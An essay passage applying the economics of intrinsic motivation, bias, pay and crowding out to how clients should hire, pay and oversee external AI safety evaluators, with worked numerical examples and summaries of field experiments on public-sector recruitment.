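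Lowering the evaluator's costs works better. A self-interested evaluator keeps the saving from free tokens, but a motivated one does more testing, because its effort is inversely proportional to *c*. If free tokens and better access cut the cost of any given level of effort by a quarter, *c* falls to $750,000 and effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The evaluator then bears $240,000 of the total cost and the client supplies the remaining $80,000 in kind. The client doesn't need a signal of effort for this, but the resources it supplies must be of little use for anything except testing the model.

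### Three things an evaluator may care about

In Ghatak's lecture, θ can stand for warm glow, mission alignment or intrinsic motivation. A single number is enough while only one evaluator tests the model and believes that the test matters. The evaluator's particular motive makes a difference once other people are also looking for the danger, or once the evaluator starts to doubt that its work has any effect.

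**Outcome concern.** Some evaluators want the danger found and do not mind who finds it. Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, describes a motive of this kind, in which employees work hard out of concern for what their effort does for a service they value. Let *V* be the value that the evaluator puts on certain discovery, and *r* the chance that somebody else would find the danger. The evaluator maximises

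*V* · [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)] − (*c*/2) · *e*²

and therefore chooses

*e* = *V* · (1 − *r*) / *c*

With *V* at $600,000 and nobody else looking for dangers, effort is 0.6. If the evaluator thinks the developer's own team would catch half of all dangers, effort drops to 0.3.

This motive does not require the evaluator to learn whether its verdict was right. People write wills to bring about outcomes that they will never see. But the evaluator has to believe that its work matters. In *Not-For-Profit Provision of Public Services* (Francois, 2003), care motivates effort only if workers believe that their effort affects the final level of provision. An evaluator that expects the developer to ignore half of its findings behaves as if *V* were half as large, and supplies effort of 0.3. The client can address this doubt by telling the evaluator what happened after each finding, though it cannot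 report on dangers that everyone missed.

Long runs of clean reports do damage that is harder to notice. When one model in ten is dangerous, an evaluator working at effort 0.6 finds a danger in 6% of its evaluations, so it has a 54% chance of finding nothing in ten evaluations. If it then wrongly concludes that only one model in twenty is dangerous, its effort halves. It finds even fewer dangers as a result, which seems to confirm its conclusion.

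**Act concern.** Other evaluators want to find the danger themselves. Economists call the satisfaction of contributing in person "warm glow", a term that James Andreoni made standard in a 1990 paper on charitable giving. If *G* is the satisfaction that the evaluator would get from certain detection by its own work, it maximises *G* · *e* − (*c*/2) · *e*², so

*e* = *G* / *c*

This formula does not include anyone else's effort. Francois (2013) observes in *Making a Difference* that Besley and Ghatak's agents belong to this group, since they benefit from the project only if they work on it.

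Act concern still works fairly well when feedback is missing. The evaluator knows when it has found a danger. When it misses one, it gets no satisfaction and never learns what it missed. Its expected satisfaction when it decides how hard to try is therefore *G* · *e*.

However, a tester's satisfaction may come from something other than finding the danger. A tester may be proud to work in AI safety, or may feel that the job is done when the report goes out. Satisfaction that doesn't depend on effort makes the tester accept a lower fee but leaves effort at 0.2, so enthusiasm or a willingness to take a pay cut doesn't show that someone will test thoroughly.

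**Professional identity.** The third motive is reluctance to fall short of the standards of one's occupation. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in a 2005 article on identity in organisations, modelled workers who lose something whenever their effort differs from what they think a member of their group should do. For an evaluator that feels a loss only when it does too little, let *s* be the standard and *T* the loss from missing it by a full unit of effort. The evaluator maximises −*T* · (*s* − *e*) − (*c*/2) · *e*² as long as *e* is below *s*, and so

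*e* = the smaller of *s* and *T* / *c*

With *T* at $800,000 and a standard of 0.7, effort is 0.7. Raising *T* to $1 million doesn't increase effort, because the evaluator has already met the standard. If colleagues come to regard 0.4 as respectable work, effort falls to 0.4, however much the evaluator would hate to be thought careless.

Identity depends least on learning the truth about the model, since the evaluator knows what it did and can compare that with what it should have done. But it does depend on having a demanding standard. Bridge inspectors and auditors get their standards from long-established professions. AI evaluators still disagree about procedures and about what counts as dangerous, so two of them could feel equally conscientious at effort levels of 0.3 and 0.8. An evaluator also judges its own performance, and without outside correction it may come to judge itself generously.

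### What happens when a second evaluator joins

A client worried about missed dangers may hire two evaluators to test the same model. Suppose both are outcome-concerned, with *V* at $600,000. Each works less because the other may find the danger, choosing *e* = 0.6 × (1 − the other's effort). Both equations hold only when each chooses 0.375. Each then misses the danger with probability 0.625, and both miss it with probability 0.39. The chance that at least one finds it is 0.61, compared with 0.60 for one evaluator working alone.

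Two act-concerned evaluators with *G* at $600,000 both keep their effort at 0.6, because neither gets any satisfaction from the other's discoveries. The chance that both miss the danger is 0.16, so the joint chance of detection is 0.84. The difference is larger with three or five evaluators than with two.

| Number of evaluators | Effort of each, if outcome-concerned | Chance that at least one finds the danger | Effort of each, if act-concerned | Chance that at least one finds the danger |
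|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Real evaluators probably have both motives, as Francois suspects workers in general do. If each of the two evaluators places half of its $600,000 value on the outcome and half on its own act of contributing, each exerts effort of 0.46, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.71.

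These figures assume that when a danger exists, one evaluator's failure to find it doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. But evaluators who use the same public tools and read the same papers will often miss the same things. If the correlation between their successes is 0.5, the two act-concerned evaluators have a 0.72 probability of finding the danger between them, and if it is 1, they do no better than one evaluator. A client should therefore choose a second evaluator for its different methods as well as its motives.

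The two outcome-concerned evaluators together spend about $141,000, where one alone would have spent $180,000. They can use the rest on a model that nobody else is testing, which may be a better use of the money, but the client still doesn't get the two thorough tests it paid for. It could try to hide each evaluator from the other, since each would then work at 0.6, but the field is so small that the secret probably wouldn't last.

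By the same reasoning, announcing that a second team will re-test a fixed share of clean reports gives a money-minded evaluator a reason to work harder, but an outcome-concerned evaluator a reason to work less, because somebody else may catch the danger. If the client re-tests one clean report in ten with a team that finds 80% of dangers, effort falls slightly, from 0.6 to 0.55. If it re-tests every clean report, the formula gives 0.12, and the evaluator does the minimum.

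Outcome concern can help even before the work starts, because an evaluator that wants the danger found may take a badly paid job for fear of who would take it otherwise. Francois gives the example of an academic department, where most professors would rather someone else were head until it seems likely that a self-interested colleague will get the post.

In the running example, suppose the client would otherwise hire an evaluator with an effort level of 0.2. An outcome-concerned evaluator would then accept any fee above $40,000 if donors covered the rest of its costs. If the alternative were just as careful, the outcome-concerned evaluator would want the full $280,000, based on its costs and its other work.

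Francois shows that this can make performance pay counterproductive even when a firm could enforce it perfectly, because a contract that guarantees good work from anyone removes the reason to volunteer. In AI evaluation the client cannot guarantee good work, so a conscientious evaluator has reason to think it matters who takes the job.

### Motivation has a direction

The main theoretical objection to relying on motivated evaluators is that people who care about a subject usually also care which way the answer comes out. Someone who took up AI evaluation out of fear of catastrophe may see danger in an ambiguous result, while someone who loves the technology may see a harmless quirk. The calculations so far leave out this bias and treat more motivation as always better for the client.

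Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, concludes that an employer should often want biased officials. Some should favour the people whose cases they handle more than the employer does, and others should be more hostile. A 2004 draft with the same title sets out the mechanism. An official investigates a case and recommends a decision, and more effort makes the recommendation more accurate. Since the official's pay depends little on accuracy, much of the effort has to come from caring about the person concerned.

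Whether an evaluator's sympathy for the person being assessed helps depends on what that person wants. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will diagnose him carefully. A tax cheat wants to escape an audit, so an inspector who sympathises with him has little reason to investigate, and the tax office does better with a suspicious inspector. The draft uses this difference to explain why social workers tend to sympathise with the people they deal with and police officers do not.

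An AI developer can be in the position of the patient or the tax cheat, depending on how much a disaster would cost it. Suppose that fixing a dangerous ability costs the developer $10 million in delay, and that a missed one leads to a disaster one time in a hundred. If a disaster would cost the developer less than $1 billion, it loses less on average from a miss than from a discovery, and an evaluator that sympathises with it has a reason not to look hard. Above $1 billion, the developer gains from a thorough test, like the patient, and sympathy helps. Much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so a regulator has reason to prefer an evaluator that is suspicious of the developer.

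Complaints strengthen this preference. As the draft points out, people contest the mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about the ones that help them. A developer will demand a re-test after a false alarm but publish an undeserved clean report, so false alarms tend to get corrected and missed dangers don't. Prendergast (2003) argues in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials avoid disputes by giving way when complaints are the main check on them, and evaluators may learn to do the same.

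In the draft, bias matters only through its effect on effort, because the employer can always obtain whatever the official has learned. A client that reads only the evaluator's report cannot do this, so bias can also affect what the evaluator writes. If an evaluator considers missing a danger *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, it will report a danger whenever it puts the probability above 1 / (1 + *k*). A client that considers a miss nine times as bad wants to hear about any danger above 10%. An evaluator that considers it 99 times as bad reports everything above 1%, and one that considers the two errors equally bad reports only dangers above 50%. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance of danger, this last evaluator will write a clean report and honestly believe that it is the right one.

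Here is what such leanings could do to the client's information, with invented rates and one dangerous model in ten.

| The evaluator's leaning | Share of dangers it reports | Share of safe models it calls dangerous | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the technology | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Shares the client's view | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4.3% |
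| Loves the technology | 30% | 0.2% | 94% | 7.2% |

A verdict is more informative when it goes against the evaluator's leaning. Of the three evaluators, the fearful one gives the most reassuring clean report, and an alarm from the enthusiast is close to proof that the model is dangerous. A client that ignored these leanings would delay many safe models because of the fearful evaluator's alarms and release many dangerous ones because of the enthusiast's clean reports.

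### Choosing a bias, or balancing it

The reply to the objection is that a client can use a bias it knows about. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, argue that political leaders appoint officials with more extreme views than their own because such officials shirk less when gathering information. Leaders can offset the bias by having someone review the officials' decisions, which encourages leaders to appoint even more extreme officials.

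An AI client could do the same with the fearful evaluator. In a hundred evaluations it raises 26 alarms, of which 8 are real. Having someone try to reproduce each alarm would separate most of the real ones from the false ones, and at $50,000 per attempt this would add $13,000 to the average cost of an evaluation. The client would learn of 8 of the 10 dangers, compared with 6 from the evaluator that shares its view. Correcting the enthusiast is much harder, because the client would have to repeat about 97 evaluations that reported no danger to find 7 hidden ones. So a client that has to accept some bias should usually choose an evaluator biased towards finding danger.

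This argument is weaker for dangers that nobody can simply reproduce. A reviewer has to judge whether a model's advice would help an amateur build a weapon, and the reviewer has biases too. If the fearful evaluator raises too many such alarms, developers and regulators may stop reading them.

The other option is to balance evaluators with opposing aims. According to the 2004 draft, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that giving agents objectives that differ from the principal's can make them work harder. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case are an example. A client could hire one evaluator to argue that a model is dangerous and another to argue that it is safe. Often the developer's own staff already argue that it is safe, with more money and better access, and then an outside evaluator inclined to suspicion supplies the opposing argument.

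Besley and Ghatak recommend an agent who shares the principal's mission, while Prendergast recommends one whose preferences differ slightly from the principal's. The two recommendations are compatible in AI evaluation. A regulator has to weigh safety against the benefits of a new model, but it hires an evaluator to search for dangers. It should want an evaluator that values finding dangers at least as much as it does, and should weigh them against the benefits itself.

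All this requires the client to know which way an evaluator leans. The 2004 draft finds that jobs of this kind can attract both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. Someone convinced that fears about AI are exaggerated could do a lot to promote that view by taking an evaluator's job and not looking very hard for problems. An evaluator's public statements, its staff's previous jobs and its donors' views all give some indication of which way it leans.

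The client can learn more from how the evaluator handles ambiguous results. METR's staff, for example, may lean towards finding danger, but they lowered their estimate for GPT-5.4 in response to the evidence. A client can ask any evaluator for similar cases, and should be wary of one whose corrections have all gone in the same direction.

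## Using the level of pay to attract evaluators who care about the work

A flat fee cannot make an evaluator work harder, but its size affects who takes the job. People who care about the work should accept less pay than people who don't, so a client might set a low fee to keep out evaluators who would do only the minimum. Economists have debated this idea for about twenty years, at first mostly in relation to nurses, and three field experiments on public-service jobs are relevant to it.

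### The argument for paying little

Heyes (2005), in *The Economics of Vocation*, argued that raising wages to fix a shortage of nurses lowers the average quality of applicants. Nursing is a vocation for some people, who will do it for less than others would, so a higher wage brings in people without the vocation. Delfgaauw and Dur (2007), in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*, studied a firm that wants to fill one vacancy and cannot observe how motivated each worker is. Posting a higher wage makes the firm more likely to fill the vacancy but lowers the average motivation it can expect from applicants.

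This kind of screening works best when the cost of effort is personal. In the running example, most of the cost has so far been cash spent on salaries and computing. Suppose instead that a researcher works alone with free access and tokens, so the cost of $500,000 × *e*² is only the burden of long evenings and dull checks. The researcher could still earn $100,000 elsewhere.

A researcher who cares only about money chooses an effort of 0.2 and needs $120,000, as before. A researcher who values being the one who finds the danger, and values full detection at $600,000, chooses an effort of 0.6. That effort brings satisfaction worth $360,000 and costs the researcher $180,000, leaving a gain of $180,000 before any pay, so this researcher would do the job unpaid.

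Most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the client approaches four researchers, and the value each puts on full detection is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $600,000.

| Fee | Lowest value on full detection at which a researcher accepts | Average effort of those who accept | Chance that all four refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $447,000 | 0.52 | 31% |
| $50,000 | $316,000 | 0.46 | 8% |
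| $80,000 | $200,000 | 0.40 | 1% |
| $120,000 | $0 | 0.33 | 0% |

Any fee below $80,000 keeps out everyone who would do only the minimum. Raising the fee to $120,000 guarantees that somebody takes the job, but average effort among those who accept is then more than a third lower than with no fee.

### What a low fee loses

Two economists disputed Heyes's conclusion in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006). They argued that low wages were one cause of the American nursing shortage, and that good pay can strengthen motivation when nurses take it as recognition. In *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, Fedele (2015) objected that Heyes's conclusion conflicts with the evidence, and built a model that separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

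For AI evaluation, the bigger difficulty is that skilled people have better alternatives. Two researchers might both value full detection at $400,000. One is as skilled as the evaluator in the running example and could earn $100,000 elsewhere. The other can reach any given chance of detection at half the cost and could earn $400,000 at a developer.

On a flat fee, the ordinary researcher chooses an effort of 0.4 and accepts anything above $20,000. The skilled researcher would choose 0.8 but needs at least $240,000. A client that offers $50,000 to screen for motivation therefore hires the ordinary researcher and gets half the detection the skilled one would provide, although both care equally about the work.

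A fee of $240,000 also attracts people who don't care about the work, but they are all unskilled, because a skilled person with no interest in the mission would need $410,000 to give up the developer's salary. Every skilled applicant at $240,000 is therefore motivated. A client that can recognise skill can pay a good deal more and still hire only motivated people, as long as the fee stays below what skilled people could earn elsewhere.

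### Experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month, and the other 41 advertised 3,750. The 2,254 applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last jobs, so the lower offer would have been a pay cut for many.

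All applicants took a three-hour exam on intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. Those at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, although Heyes's argument implies that they would score lower. The higher wage raised the share of offers that candidates accepted from 42.9% to 58%.

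The motivation score came from people who wanted the job and could probably guess which answers would help them get it. The researchers also did not study how well the recruits later performed.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting health promoters in villages where it had not worked before. The promoters would visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers, and earn their money by selling goods such as soap and salt at a margin. Since these earnings varied widely, Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job as paying well or badly. One leaflet said that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month, another 30,000 on average, and a third at least 7,000.

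Deserranno describes the experiment in detail in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015). The experiment covered 315 villages, each randomly assigned one of the leaflets. The high-pay leaflet drew more applicants overall than the low-pay one. It made women who had never volunteered in health care three times as likely to apply, but past volunteers 36% less likely. BRAC hired 301 promoters. When Deserranno invited them to give money privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the high-pay leaflet gave 55% less than those recruited with the low-pay one.

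They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some may have quit out of disappointment, because they earned less than they had expected. But the effect shrank by 40% and lost statistical significance once Deserranno controlled for the promoters' social motivation, so part of it probably came from who had applied. The more socially motivated promoters also visited more households and provided more checks on mothers.

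The donations are stronger evidence about motivation than the Mexican exam, because donating meant giving up money and the promoters already had the job.

In Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied the career prospects they advertised rather than pay. The government was hiring two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, the recruitment posters promised a path to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, the posters invited people to serve their community. The researchers collected data on 1,585 applicants who came for interviews.

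The career posters attracted people with better exam results. These applicants were also slightly less attached to the community on average, though that difference could be due to chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results, attachment was about the same under both posters. The hiring panels chose mostly from this top group, and the two sets of recruits had identical average scores for social motivation.

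All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about their career prospects, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied. Over 18 months, the assistants recruited with career posters made 413 household visits, compared with 319 for the others, an increase of 29%, while reporting similar hours. The share of young children who were underweight was about a quarter lower in the areas they served, although this estimate is less precise than the one for visits.

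The scores for social motivation have the same weakness as those in Mexico, because applicants reported their own attachment on the day of their interview. The visits and the children's weights don't depend on what applicants said about themselves, so the Zambian experiment is the best evidence that ambitious recruits can serve a mission well.

### Why the results differ

Deserranno argues that people who don't know a job use its pay to judge what it is like. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women in 231 other villages, those who saw the high-pay leaflet were 17% more likely than those who saw the low-pay one to think that promoters worked to earn money rather than to improve health. They also expected to spend more of their time selling. Applicants in Mexico and Zambia knew the employer, and the salaried government jobs they applied for didn't combine service with selling, so a better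 offer changed their view of the job less.

Such a signal can make the job less attractive despite the higher pay. Suppose a high fee convinces the researcher who would have worked for nothing that the job is mainly about reassuring developers, and the value this researcher puts on full detection drops from $600,000 to $300,000. The satisfaction left after the cost of effort then falls from $180,000 to $45,000, so the job is less attractive than before if the fee has risen by less than $135,000. If the researcher takes it anyway, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

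The experiments also differed in how much potential applicants varied in ability. The leaflets in Uganda didn't change applicants' education or income, and Deserranno suspects this is because the women in these villages varied too little in either. A higher wage can't attract more able people where there are few of them. In Zambia, applicants' exam results varied widely, and the panels could choose the best of nearly five interviewed candidates per position.

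Ashraf and colleagues give three conditions for finding a similar effect elsewhere. The job must do visible social good, employers must know enough about applicants to pick the most able, and ability must pay better outside the job than in it. The last condition makes the most able applicants the most motivated as well, since they give up the most by applying. The researchers expect a stronger effect where a developed private sector rewards ability highly, as the AI industry does.

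### Competing with developers for staff

A client usually hires an organisation, which then sets its staff's pay. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told potential donors that METR competes directly with developers for staff, and that fundraising limits its recruitment to some extent because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. METR takes no money from developers, so its donors in effect decide how much it can pay.

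METR does not use low pay to screen applicants. Its *Careers* page offers "base salaries competitive with top AI labs." In May 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 a year. By June 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff* advert, which merges its researcher roles, offered $286,000 to $503,000. Another 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, has a range that stops at $450,000, but METR says it may pay exceptional researchers much more. *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers a security engineer up to $579,000.

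METR's pay for researchers has clearly risen, although the roles are not identical and the 2026 figures come from job sites that copied the adverts. In the example's terms, METR has moved towards the fee that skilled people need.

An evaluator can raise pay only so far before it weakens the screen. If it matched everything a developer offers, skilled people would give up nothing by joining, and some would join without caring about the mission. METR is probably still below that point, because developers can add company shares to a salary and a nonprofit has none to give. But the gap between its pay and a developer's is likely smaller than the gap between a charity's pay and a technology company's, so a client shouldn't assume that everyone at an evaluator has made a large sacrifice.

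Motivated people also work for developers. In an online discussion, Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had several years' experience of technical AI safety work, though she expected to be wrong about a couple of them. This complicates the comparison with Zambia, where most applicants were farmers and the alternative to the health job offered no similar mission. A skilled researcher may think a developer's safety team also does good. If the researcher in the example expected $100,000 worth of satisfaction from such a job, the lowest fee they would accept at an independent evaluator would rise from $240,000 to $340,000.

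Those who still choose the evaluator then differ from the others mainly in what they believe about outside scrutiny, not in how much they care about safety. This helps the client, because that belief is close to the mission the client wants an evaluator to share.

The discussion began with a dispute over the backgrounds of METR's staff. Barnes had written that only two or three employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the names on the staff list were familiar from four to eight years around the field, and listed 14 people with their previous roles. Barnes answered that many of these people had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, and corrected her original claim, calling it an overstatement.

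The two accounts are compatible. Few of the 14 seem to have left a technical safety job for METR, but most had shown an interest in AI risk before METR could offer them a high salary. For a client, that history is evidence of motivation, but also of a shared outlook, and a team that has worried about AI risk for years may lean towards finding danger.

### What to ask a team before hiring it

A client should settle the fee before asking for evidence that a team cares about the work. Delfgaauw and Dur (2005), in an earlier version of their paper, show that job seekers may hide their motivation in an interview, because a firm that knows they love the work will offer them less. This happens when the firm has enough bargaining power, and committing to a minimum wage can help. An evaluator negotiating its fee has the same reason to appear indifferent. Once the fee is fixed, the client instead has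 to worry that the evaluator will exaggerate its motivation.

The client can ask what the team's members did in the field before anyone paid them for it. Deserranno's results support asking this, since health promoters who had volunteered before BRAC came to offer jobs were 13 percentage points less likely to quit.

In AI safety, unpaid and poorly paid work is harder to interpret, since a fellowship or an open-source project can also lead to a well-paid job at a developer. Such work also becomes weaker evidence of motivation once people know that clients look for it. If 60% of motivated teams and 10% of unmotivated ones have a record of unpaid work, a client that starts with even odds should put the chance that a team with a record is motivated at 86%. If the share of unmotivated teams with a record rises to 40% because some acquire one to win contracts, that chance drops to 60%. Work that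 someone did years ago or anonymously is better evidence than a project that began shortly before the bid.

**Pay forgone.** The client can ask whether members of the team turned down better offers, and how much they gave up. The argument for low pay relies on this as a sign that people care about the work, but it can mislead in several ways. A candidate can describe an informal conversation with a developer as an offer, so the client should ask to see the offer in writing. A person may have had few alternatives at the time. Barnes said that more than one of METR's staff had joined when personal circumstances meant they gave up unusually little by doing so. A low salary now may also be an investment, if two years at a respected evaluator lead to a senior job at a developer.

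An organisation can also accept a low fee as an investment. A company that sells other services to developers might test a model for almost nothing to build the relationship, and its low price would then reflect how much it values the developer's goodwill. The client can ask what else the organisation sells and to whom, and whether its staff have agreed not to work for developers for some time after the evaluation.

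The client can ask the evaluator for an example of a finding it published against its own interest, losing money, access or friends as a result. Which findings go against its interest depends on who supports it. A company that lives on developers' contracts risks losing business when it reports danger, while a nonprofit whose donors fear AI may find it harder to publish a reassuring result.

An evaluator can fake this sign by criticising a developer that will never hire it, or by adding a few minor complaints to a favourable report. It can also show the client the one report in which it was brave and leave out several in which it was timid. A full list of past engagements, including those that led to no publication, would reveal such omissions, though confidentiality clauses may prevent the evaluator from providing one. With this list, the client can ask the developers on it whether they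 objected to any of the findings.

The client should also ask how the evaluator tests the skill of the people it hires, because high pay without good selection attracts anyone who wants the money. METR's process may include take-home tests, technical interviews and a paid work trial of about two days on site. Such a trial gives an employer information close to what the Zambian panels got from exam results. It reveals little about motivation, since almost anyone will work hard for two days while a potential employer is watching.

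## Protecting motivation and professional identity during the work

After a motivated evaluator on a flat fee starts work, the client can still add a bonus, ask for records, praise good work, or tell the evaluator what became of its findings. Some of these measures can lower the evaluator's effort. Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on them, mostly with tasks whose results anyone can count.

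### Why a bonus can lower effort

Crowding out is the loss of intrinsic motivation that pay or control can cause. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) explains it without assuming that people dislike being paid. In its model, the employer knows something about the task that the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant it is, and sets the pay with that knowledge. The worker then tries to infer from the offer what the employer knows. If employers tend to offer bonuses for unpleasant tasks, a bonus suggests that the task is unpleasant. The money still gives the worker a reason to try harder, but this inference reduces their motivation.

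An AI evaluation's client often knows better than the evaluator whether anyone will act on the findings. Suppose the evaluator in the running example would value full detection at $600,000 if the client acts on every finding and at $200,000 if the client ignores most of them. It thinks both kinds of client are equally likely, so it values full detection at $400,000 on average and chooses an effort of 0.4.

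Now the client offers a bounty of $1 million for a confirmed danger. Since one model in ten is dangerous, this adds $100,000 to the value of full detection, and effort should rise to 0.5. But the evaluator may reason that a client planning to shelve the findings needs a bounty more, because it expects the evaluator to lose interest. If the evaluator now puts the chance of a responsive client at one in four, it values detection at $300,000 before the bounty, and its effort stays at 0.4. The client pays an average of $40,000 and gets no extra testing. If the client drops the bounty next time and the evaluator's opinion doesn't recover, effort falls to 0.3. Bénabou and Tirole derive the same pattern in a more general model, where rewards have a weak effect while they last and do harm once the employer withdraws them.

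Crowding out in this model depends on two conditions. The client must know something that the evaluator doesn't, which Bénabou and Tirole consider more likely in new occupations than in standardised jobs. Clients must also be more inclined to offer a bonus when what they know is discouraging, and this may not hold for AI evaluation. A developer that offers money for confirmed dangers is paying for bad news about its own product, so the evaluator might conclude that the developer is serious about safety. The bounty would then strengthen motivation, which economists call crowding in.

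In the model, an unconditional payment can also signal confidence. A higher flat fee only persuaded the evaluator to accept the job in the earlier calculations, but if the evaluator also takes a generous fee as a sign that the client thinks highly of its ability, effort may rise a little. Deserranno's leaflets in Uganda had the opposite effect on some applicants, so a client should explain why a fee is high.

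Bénabou and Tirole added reputation to the account of motivation in a 2006 paper. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Incentives and prosocial behavior*, people do good for a mixture of intrinsic, extrinsic and reputational motives that others cannot tell apart, and they also want to think well of themselves. An evaluator that spends an extra week on a test for a flat fee shows its colleagues that it cares about the result. If a bounty were on offer, they might think it did the extra work for the money, so it would get less credit.

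### What the payment experiments found

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiments on small payments, and their 1998 working paper gives the full results. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels for turning up and answered 50 questions from a university entrance test. One group got nothing for correct answers, and three other groups got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each. In the second, 90 pairs of teenagers collected for charity door to door. Some pairs were unpaid, and others received the equivalent of 1% or 10% of what they collected.

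| What the experimenters counted | No payment | Smallest payment | Larger payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 | 34.7 (1 shekel), 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Average shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 | 219 (10%) |

People who were paid a little did worse than those who were paid nothing, though those who were paid more did better than those who were paid a little. Most people seem not to have expected this. When the experimenters offered 53 other students a share of a quiz-taker's success and asked whether they wanted to give up part of it to pay the quiz-taker 0.1 shekel per answer, 46 chose to pay.

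The result is less solid than its fame suggests. In both experiments, even if payment made no difference, a gap this large between no payment and the smallest payment would arise by chance about one time in ten. Much of the gap in the quiz came from people who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the smallest payment answered fewer than 16 questions correctly, compared with six of the 40 unpaid students. Without these students, the smallest-payment group averaged 30.7 and the unpaid group 33.1, and the difference is not significant. Giving up doesn't explain everything, though, because the ten most successful unpaid pairs in the charity collection raised 439 shekels on average, while the ten best pairs on 1% raised only 316.

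Psychologists usually measure instead whether people continue a task in their free time after the reward has ended. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 such studies. Rewards that depended on doing, finishing or succeeding at the task lowered this measure by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that in this literature people who received a fixed amount whatever they did kept their motivation, as did people who learned of the reward only afterwards. This is good news for clients, because a flat fee did the least damage to motivation of any form of pay.

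Later work has cast doubt on the size of these effects. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and objected that typical experiments omit some measures of performance, which might contradict the ones they report. The samples were also typically small, with a median of 15 people per experimental condition, a figure Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) cite from the same review in *Financial Incentives and Performance*.

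Cala and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. In field experiments, the corrected effect of financial incentives on performance was close to zero. In laboratory experiments it was positive but tiny, with a correlation of about 0.07. These averages weaken the case that bonuses improve performance, but they also give little support to the claim that bonuses usually do harm.

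Some individual findings have held up. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) found that thank-you gifts can reduce donations, and a 2024 replication of one of the experiments got the same result. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted the quantity of people's work and intrinsic motivation better predicted its quality, which bears directly on evaluators.

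The evidence against small bonuses is only suggestive, but the evidence that they help is no stronger. A client that wants to reward evaluators for confirmed dangers should offer a bonus large enough to be an incentive on its own, which for the motivated evaluator in the earlier example meant $2 million. A bonus of a few thousand dollars carries the full risk of being misread but gives almost no incentive.

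### Asking for records without showing distrust

Control can send the same message as a bonus. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to the other player, the principal, who received double the number passed. Before the transfer, the principal could either leave the amount to the agent or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. The agents stated in advance how much they would pass in each case.

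Most principals chose not to impose a minimum, even though a selfish agent passes on nothing without one, and on average they were right. Agents passed on about 12 points under the 5-point minimum, compared with 25 when the principal left them free. The 20-point minimum did almost no harm, with agents passing on 25 points under it and 27 without it. The weaker minimum did more harm because it offended the generous agents and forced little out of the selfish ones.

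Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the 5- and 10-point versions four times with 476 people. They found that control lowered some people's effort, but usually not by enough to make control a bad idea. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (*Legitimacy of Control*, 2011) found that the loss was smaller when control wasn't aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal.

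The difference between the original study and the repetitions matters a lot to a client. Suppose the client demands the documented baseline from the earlier example, raising the minimum effort from 0.2 to 0.4. This gains 0.2 from every evaluator that would otherwise do the minimum. But a motivated evaluator working at 0.6 may resent the demand, or take 0.4 as the standard the client expects. If its effort falls to 0.4, the demand raises average effort only when fewer than half of all evaluators are motivated. If its effort falls only to 0.55, the demand raises average effort as long as fewer than 80% are motivated.

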